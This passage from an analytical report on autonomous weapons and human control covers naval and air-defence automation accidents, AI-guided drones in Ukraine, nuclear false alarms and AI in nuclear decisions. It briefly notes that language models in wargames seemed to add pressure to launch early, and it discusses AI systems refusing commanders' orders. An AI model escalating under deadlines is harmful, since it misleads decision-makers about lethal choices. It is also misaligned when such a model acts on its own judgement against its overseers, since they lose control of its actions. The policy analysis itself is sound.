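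Human troops also commit atrocities that a machine might not. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before it fires. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cites an Army survey of American troops in Iraq in which only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them. He claims only that such robots could eventually do better than soldiers, and has supported a moratorium until they can.

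Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, replied that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, and that proportionality requires human judgement rather than calculation. Better machine vision would weaken the first objection but not the second. Human Rights Watch added in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that compassion also restrains soldiers, and that a dictator could use unfeeling robots against his own people without fearing that they would change sides.

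Arkin worries mainly about soldiers who break the rules, while Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about leaders who do. Robots could therefore reduce massacres by frightened or vengeful troops and also make it easier for a leader to order one. My Lai had elements of both problems. A robot with a working ethical governor would not have shot infants out of revenge. But the captain also told his men that everyone in the hamlet would be an enemy, and a robot acting on this briefing might have attacked too.

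An AI could be built to refuse unlawful orders, and might do so more consistently than people. But military leaders dislike weapons that might disobey, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude showed. The AI may also have little information beyond what its commanders give it, and a leader with a good AI adviser could search for the legal argument most likely to make it comply. Whoever controls the software can also retrain it, while the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had no way to change what Alpha's soldiers remembered of Vilnius.

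That makes the proposed ban on domestic use the most valuable of the safeguards for autonomous weapons, although a leader could still repeal it. The ban would do little to weaken a country in a foreign war, because the country could use autonomous weapons against an invading army and still rely on human soldiers and police in its own capital.

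## Weapons that fire faster than people can decide

A gunner who doubts an order needs at least a few seconds to act on that doubt. Crews defending a ship or a base against missiles may not have that much time, so armed forces have long automated part of the decision. At least 30 countries had such defences by the mid-2010s.

### What the crew sets beforehand

American cruisers and destroyers use a system called Aegis. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, radar detects an object, computers merge data from several sensors into a single track, operators select a weapon, and software calculates when to fire. The whole sequence can take seconds. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is the last defence against missiles that get through. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages them without immediate human supervision, according to Watts's *Written Evidence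 (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament.

When the US Army's Patriot air-defence system is in automatic mode, an operator can still veto an engagement by stopping the launch or aborting the missile in flight (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

People exercise much of their judgement when they choose a weapon's settings. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the settings on USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser. The software would label an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. It would also alert the crew to aircraft approaching within certain distances. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so somebody had to lift the hold before it could shoot.

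Officers can spend a week in port debating a speed threshold. Once a missile is incoming, a supervisor can still hold fire, change mode or abort an interceptor, but has no time to reconsider the threshold.

### The time budget for one missile

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). The crew wants to destroy it at least 5 kilometres from the ship, using an interceptor that flies at 900 metres per second.

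| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 28 km to 5 km | 77 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Detecting and tracking it (assumed) | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Left for the decision | 61 seconds | 10 seconds |

A crew can press a button within ten seconds, but can hardly check whether the radar is right in that time. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, the crew has two and a half seconds for each. Reserving time for a second shot, in case the first misses, could use up what remains.

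Ballistic missiles are launched from further away but move faster. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi type and three to four minutes for another, and defenders see only part of the flight.

If a person had to examine every target during such attacks, the ship would often be lost. But the best-documented accidents with these systems involved aircraft, which are slower than most missiles, and the crews had more time than the table shows.

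### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. Two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people aboard.

Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out. So it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that Aegis identified the plane correctly and the crew ignored it. But it did correctly record that the plane was climbing steadily and that the only transponder code the plane sent was of a kind that civilian aircraft use.

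The first mistake was in a standing regional order to treat everything from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator followed it and gave the plane that label as it crossed the coast. The software's own rule would not have given it that label, because the plane was flying far too low and slowly.

Another operator then checked the plane's transponder. He had aimed his query at the airfield and left it there for about 90 seconds while the plane flew on, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He read a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the plane was an F-14.

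After that, the crew interpreted nearly everything as confirmation. The plane did not answer radio warnings, though its pilot was probably not listening to that frequency. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. In the half-minute before the order to fire, a sailor said the plane was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was reportedly shouting, but the plane was climbing past 12,000 feet. Several of the crew later remembered it at about 7,800 feet. It passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

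Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, and he spent much of that time watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and hard turns were throwing books off the desks. The correct altitude was on a console in front of his air-defence adviser, who never looked at it.

The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had more attention to spare. Her captain saw the same plane at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship.

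Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. This suggests that adding people doesn't always make a weapon safer. But it doesn't show that Aegis should have decided alone, because a machine that acted on the label "assumed enemy" might also have fired.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an attacker could also have struck from the plane's true height. Crist's view seems more convincing, because Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, for lack of electronic evidence that the plane was a fighter.

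Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens that commanders watch, to make the transponder query follow the aircraft automatically, and to train crews with simulated airliners among the threats. Crist committed to correcting the order on aircraft from Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised new displays and psychological testing for operators. Nobody faced discipline, and the Pentagon had one administrative censure withdrawn, according to a memo accompanying the US Department of Defense's report.

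### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Vincennes crew overrode good data. Fifteen years later, Patriot crews in the invasion of Iraq trusted bad data.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. With about a minute to act, the crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the error to several problems. The software's criteria for identifying such missiles covered types from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had failed without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United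 States, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The software had already counted the missing transponder reply as evidence of a missile, so when the crew queried the transponder again, they were repeating the test that had just misled them, not making an independent check. A single broken transponder made both tests fail, which is known as a common-cause failure. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because its path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

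Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a launch. The arrangement failed within days, when interference between radars made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing several batteries ordered launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare, but at least one battery was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as its launcher was ready. According to Hawley, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile, and the pilot was killed.

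Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned in 1992 that the automatic mode would cause the Army trouble. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets to confuse with targets.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, a low rate of one per 20,500 sorties, but those shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

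American investigators found that the crew in the Tornado case had followed the rules and were not negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry recommended work on transponder failures and closer coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should test its transponder with a controller after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

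The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission first, but Iraq fired no more of them. Hawley writes that by 2017 the Army had added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but had not made training much longer. Operators still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He thinks the official requirement for human control has often meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

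Hawley supports automatic fire against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators, but he objects to leaving a bored and lightly trained crew to catch the machine's rare mistakes. A general described the crew's job in an email as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

### The same mistake in 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The strike group had shot down missiles and drones in the same period, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that the transponder system and the data link between ships and aircraft had repeatedly malfunctioned for weeks. Gettysburg's crew thought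 all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice friendly markings on what the screen had labelled a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The crew of the first jet ejected, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The supervisors had the means to stop the engagement and a direct plea to do so, but it was over before they acted.

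### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy than speed. Both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, and a low-flying drone may also lose contact behind trees. Many developers have therefore added software for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software follows that shape and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

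When a weapon guides itself to a target the pilot has chosen, the pilot can no longer break off the attack if a child appears. For decades, soldiers have fired missiles that work on the same principle. A bigger change comes when software also chooses the target. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto what they find, are the weapons most likely to work this way.

Outsiders find it hard to establish how much of a weapon's autonomy soldiers use. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) compares 24 loitering munitions, partly using manufacturers' brochures, which describe what a weapon can do but not which functions soldiers switch on.

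The best figures for Ukraine come from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who reported in March 2025 that software mostly assisted pilots and that full autonomy was still a goal. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, only about 10,000 (0.5%) had AI guidance. Bondar also reported that such guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though these figures don't measure whether the targets were the right ones. An improvement that large is a strong reason to buy more, so the share of drones with AI guidance has probably grown since.

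Two reports from June 2025 suggest where the technology was heading. Ukraine's security service said that when drones in its raid on Russian bomber bases lost their signal, they switched to AI and followed a planned route to their targets. Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims come from a government at war. The parts inside a captured drone can show that it was able to choose a target, but not whether its operators let it do so.

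Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot can see through the drone's camera until impact.

### Limits in place of a last look

If nobody can intervene at the last moment, people have to exercise their judgement before launch, by setting limits on the weapon. A commander can restrict what type of object a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Pentagon policy already requires some of these limits, and campaigners want a treaty that requires such limits.

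A drone might recognise 90% of the military targets it sees but mistake 1% of civilian vehicles or boats for targets. Over a stretch of sea with one warship and two fishing boats, about 2% of the objects it flagged would, on average, be civilian. Over a town with five tanks and 2,000 cars, the same software would flag an average of 20 cars and between four and five tanks, so about 80% of the objects it flagged would be civilian.

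*Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, similarly argues that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, raise fewer concerns. One reason is that a fixed position confines them to an area whose context the operator understands. Another is that they shoot at incoming projectiles, which carry no people.

Civilian air traffic can be heavy even over the sea. In 1988 more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf, and air corridors covered over half of it. Restricting a weapon to fast objects at very low altitude would have protected Iran Air Flight 655, but restricting it only to the Gulf would not have.

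Time limits matter because the other limits depend on facts that can change. A road may hold only military trucks at noon and be full of fleeing families by three. A cap on the number of attacks can stop a fault from causing twenty more mistakes before anybody notices, though it can't prevent the first. Gettysburg's crew fired at a second friendly jet within about a minute of firing at the first.

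Such limits are enough when almost everything in the area that fits the description is a lawful target and will remain one while the weapon is active. They work much less well in towns. A weapon can correctly recognise a tank and still strike it beside a crowded bus. Whether the harm is excessive depends on who is nearby at that moment. A commander could set limits that assume the worst case, but in most towns that would rule out the attack.

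### When automated forces meet

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, worries in *Army of None* (2018) about a "flash war" between two sides that both use such weapons. Neither side will reveal its software, so each tests its machines against a guess about the enemy's. Two systems that each behave as intended might then provoke each other, and the fighting could spread before a commander understood what was happening.

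He takes the name from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster still. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

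A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in two respects. War has no exchange that can halt both sides at once, as Scharre himself stresses, and no one can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. A program can trade thousands of times in a few seconds, while missiles take time to fly and ships run out of them. The feedback also requires weapons that can trigger each other. Two ships whose Phalanx guns shoot only at incoming missiles could sit side by side for years without firing at each other. The risk arises when a system is also allowed to fire at the aircraft, ship or battery it identifies as its attacker. Even a terrible accident need not escalate once people are making the decisions again. Iran did not go to war with the United States over Flight 655, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later.

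There is no public case of a flash war, so nobody can say how likely one is. But a country can reduce the risk without its enemies' agreement by letting machines shoot down weapons coming at its forces while requiring a person to approve any shot at whoever launched them. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to decide, but the launcher will usually still be within reach a few minutes later.

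## Nuclear warning and launch

A ship's crew may have seconds to react to a missile. The leader of a nuclear-armed country would have minutes, but the decision could kill millions of people, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

Much of the time pressure comes from a policy choice. American land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations Russia knows, so the United States keeps the option of firing them before incoming warheads arrive. Strategists call this launch on warning, or launch under attack. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, traces the option to Cold War plans to destroy Soviet missile bases, airfields and command centres as fast as possible once warning of an attack came.

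### From a sensor to a launch order

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine nearer the coast could arrive in about half that time. The United States would have to complete every step within the missile's flight time to launch before the warheads land.

| Step | Who acts | Time | Power to stop a launch |
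|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites, then radars | First few minutes | None |
| Assessment | Officers at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command | Minutes | Can judge the alarm false |
| Conference | President, defense secretary, senior officers | Shared with the decision | Officials can advise |
| Decision | President | Under 10 minutes, by some estimates | Can wait or decline |
| Transmission | Pentagon and Strategic Command | Included in the launch times below | Can question the order but not overrule it |
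| Launch | Missile and submarine crews | As little as 2 minutes from land, 15 from a submarine | Can refuse, with limited effect |

Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Radars then track the missiles, within minutes if they came from a submarine and several minutes later if they came from Russia. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes this use of two different physical effects as a critical feature of the design. Sunlight can cause a false detection by a heat sensor but not by a radar.

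In 1980, officers discussed doubtful signals in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference". A "threat assessment conference" then brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The third stage, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

Today the president would join an emergency conference to hear what the sensors had detected and what the options were. A military aide carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president can choose one or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. He then identifies himself with codes from a card and gives the order. Preparing the plans in advance is an extreme case of pre-structuring, but it is necessary because no president could draft a nuclear war plan in ten minutes.

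### Who can refuse

The officers at NORAD can stop the process by judging an alarm false. Once the president has decided to launch, nobody has comparable power to stop it. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's "sole authority" to order a launch to a 1948 National Security Council policy. General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 that as chairman of the Joint Chiefs he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. He would help confirm that the order came from the president and that the president understood its implications.

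Officers must still refuse an unlawful order. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. A missile crew is in a weaker position, because it receives a valid code without the evidence behind it. If one crew refused, other crews could launch the same land-based missiles.

These rules protect better against a rogue officer than against a reckless president. The president can also order a nuclear first strike when no missiles are incoming and there is plenty of time to consult. Several bills in Congress would restrict first use or require the Pentagon to notify Congress beforehand, but they would not give a president more time to judge an alarm.

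### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. Some officers had also doubted the warning from the start because tensions with Moscow were low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

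Software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

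Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that this alarm nearly reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but waited for confirmation before calling him. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates may have the wrong date. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) links the 3 a.m. call to an alarm in June 1980, which began at about 2:25 a.m.

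A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles launched from land. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

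Senators Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference 24 minutes into the alarm, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The senators accepted the explanation that the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, because NORAD had already reported several times that there was no attack.

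Three days later, engineers managed to reproduce the fault, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference. Podvig observes that the checklists had no option for an officer who did not trust the machine.

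The military changed several procedures after June. Under most conditions, duty officers at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors. NORAD got its first screen showing what it was sending to everyone else. The Joint Chiefs also told commanders not to move forces until somebody had confirmed the threat, according to a military history held by the National Security Archive.

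Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are defensible, because starting a bomber's engines can easily be reversed and is many steps short of an attack. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, points out that the same fault could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

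### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites when a computer indicated that missiles were coming from the United States, five in the usual account. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed the launches. Partly for these reasons, he contradicted the computer and told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he could not be sure.

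Petrov could not launch anything, and the system automatically sent such alarms to higher command centres, at least three of which would have assessed this one. Soviet plans also relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a warning would at most have led to a preliminary command to ready the forces. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide. Petrov's report reduced the danger of retaliation, but nobody can say by how much.

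On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was reportedly switched on. Further tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

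In this case the procedure meant to prevent an alarm failed, but a few more minutes of radar data resolved the alarm. Analysts disagree about how seriously Russia's leaders took the threat. The Cold War was over, which made a surprise American attack hard to believe.

### The submarine B-59

The most dangerous moment of this kind may have involved no warning system. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped grenades and practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had endured extreme heat and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). They were out of contact with Moscow and had a nuclear torpedo on board.

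Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, alone refused.

The evidence for such a vote is weak. Orlov recalled that Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov spoke about the episode at a conference in 1997 but avoided discussing his own part in it. The National Security Archive nevertheless considers his talk an implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. Peace News had once described Arkhipov as the man who saved the world. It later called the story "a little more complicated" but still thinks he played a key role.

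Savitsky most plausibly changed his mind after talking to a calm colleague of equal or higher standing. That is a real but fragile check. Savitsky had no second sensor to consult and no way to ask Moscow whether there was a war.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a real attack always sets off the alarm. Over 100,000 days, there would be one real attack and 100 false alarms on average, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

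That figure changes a lot with new evidence. In the table, the second sensor is independent of the first, detects 99% of real attacks, and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm on an ordinary day | 1% |
| The second sensor also detects an attack | 50% |
| The second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

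Nobody knows the true daily chance of an attack, but there are some figures for false alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held four threat assessment conferences, or one every 137 days. If false alarms this serious occur at that rate, and the chance of attack is still 1 in 100,000 a day, only about 0.14% of such alarms would signal a real attack. Officers also held 147 missile display conferences about signals that might have threatened North America, or one every four days. Alarms that frequent could easily make an officer too relaxed. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that the "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him.

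A warning system that learns only from sensor data can entirely miss how rare attacks are. No sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. If half of the training examples were attacks, and the software detected all of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would learn to rate each alarm as 99.9% likely to be a real attack. In service, with the daily chances assumed above, the same alarm would be right only 1% of the time, because attacks would be much rarer than in the training data.

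Developers can correct for this by entering a realistic probability of attack. But that probability depends on politics and may change within hours, and no data set contains it. Petrov used this kind of political knowledge when he asked what an American president would be trying to achieve by launching five missiles. An enemy who understood his reasoning could exploit it by starting with a small attack that looked like a fault.

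Even a 1% chance of attack justifies reversible steps such as starting engines, but not a launch, which would be a catastrophic mistake 99 times out of 100. Critics of launch on warning therefore want to remove the option, so that a president has to wait for better information. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the option reply that nothing requires the president to launch and that the United States has forces that would survive an attack. They also think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. But the surviving forces seem to support the critics' case more, because a president loses much less by waiting if submarines can retaliate later.

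### What near misses cannot measure

Something stopped the danger in each of these cases, but that does not show that human checks work nearly every time. If a failed check had led to a full nuclear war, there would probably be no historians to record it.

Suppose ten alarms could have led to war. If people had a 99% chance of stopping each one from doing so, the world would get through all ten about 90% of the time. If they had only a 70% chance, it would do so about 3% of the time. In both cases, the survivors would count ten successes out of ten. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that the danger was small, but no one can work out the success rate from the tally alone.

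Researchers can measure the earlier steps. At least 143 of the 147 possibly threatening signals in 1979 and 1980 never reached a threat assessment conference. This record indicates how well officers filtered out harmless signals, but not how they would handle a convincing false alarm in a crisis. The count is also incomplete because NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers before June 1980. Much less is public about Soviet alarms.

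The cases are more useful for showing how alarms ended. An independent source of evidence helped in 1979 and 1980, and the lack of confirmation from such a source supported Petrov's judgement that the alarm he faced was false. Extra time mattered in 1995 and aboard B-59. Procedures sometimes made things worse.

### Where AI could enter

AI could influence a nuclear decision without being allowed to launch missiles. In warning, it could distinguish missile launches from fires and sunlight, or combine readings from many sensors into one assessment. In planning, it could track mobile missile launchers, choose targets and prepare new options during a crisis. It could also advise a leader by summarising the evidence or predicting an enemy's response.

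Software that recognises harmless signals faster could leave the president more minutes to think. A program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data would have exposed the June 1980 fault at once, although such a program needs only a simple rule and no AI.

Merging the sensors' data is riskier. As with targeting software, an officer who sees only the combined result may never learn that the sensors disagree. Using the same software to interpret both the satellite and the radar data also risks a common-cause failure.

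Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if officers had seen an assessment by a sophisticated algorithm instead of a row of numbers. The numbers looked absurd, and a call to NORAD could confirm that no sensor had detected anything. An AI-generated assessment might look coherent even when it was wrong, and NORAD's staff might not know how the software had produced it. Podvig thinks the basic design of the warning network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether it uses AI.

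Planning tools could create pressure to launch early even if they made no errors. A country that believes another's AI can find its hidden missiles and submarines has more reason to launch before it loses them. Advice from language models could add to this pressure if the models respond to deadlines in a real crisis as they seemed to in wargames.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is the best-known system for automating part of a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built it because its leaders feared in the 1980s that an American strike could kill them and destroy their communications before they could order retaliation.

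Perimeter was semi-automatic, according to the National Security Archive. It could operate only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

Perimeter arguably made the world safer, because a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. But it left the last decision to a handful of isolated people who could hardly have checked who had started the war or whether it had ended. Blair was uneasy that it put launch orders "in the hands of a few, with so ...".

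A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know how much of it Russia has automated since the 1980s.

### Promises to keep people in control

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France each committed to human control of nuclear weapons. The American commitment was unusually broad. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which would include much of the warning process.

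In Lima on 16 November 2024, two years before their countries' wider talks on AI, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was politically important because China had not previously made this commitment jointly with the United States. It was not a treaty, and it didn't define control or include a means of verification. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then.

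Current American law is also limited. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and the validation of messages from the commanders who transmit the order. The section sets no penalty or test. It also endorses AI for early warning networks and planning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, presents this combination of safeguards and support for AI as a strength.

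Congress is considering a stricter rule. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. By mid-November, Congress had not negotiated and passed a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

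The ban would be worth having, because it would outlast a change of Pentagon policy and rule out an American version of Perimeter that could launch without a human decision. A president could still order a launch because software had classified a fault as an attack. To reduce that risk, Congress could require that officers in the emergency conference see each sensor's readings separately from any AI assessment, and that someone outside the software's chain of analysis confirm those readings.

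## Assessing a strike and correcting mistakes

A country might not survive long enough to learn from a mistaken nuclear launch. In a conventional war, another strike nearly always follows, so staff examine each one to find out what the weapon hit, whether to attack again and whether civilians died. Their findings can help prevent the same mistake in the next strike.

### The three phases of battle damage assessment

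American forces divide battle damage assessment into three phases.

| Phase | What staff want to know | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and what did it break? | The attacking force and its intelligence staff |
| 2. Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | Intelligence staff at the regional command, with help from national agencies |
| 3. Wider effect | What did the strike do to the enemy's system and to the campaign? | The Defense Intelligence Agency |

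After an attack on a fuel depot, for example, the first pictures might show two of its five storage tanks burning. In phase two, analysts might find that the depot can still supply trucks from the other three. In phase three, they would work out whether the enemy's battle tanks were running short of fuel. This phase takes longest because analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence.

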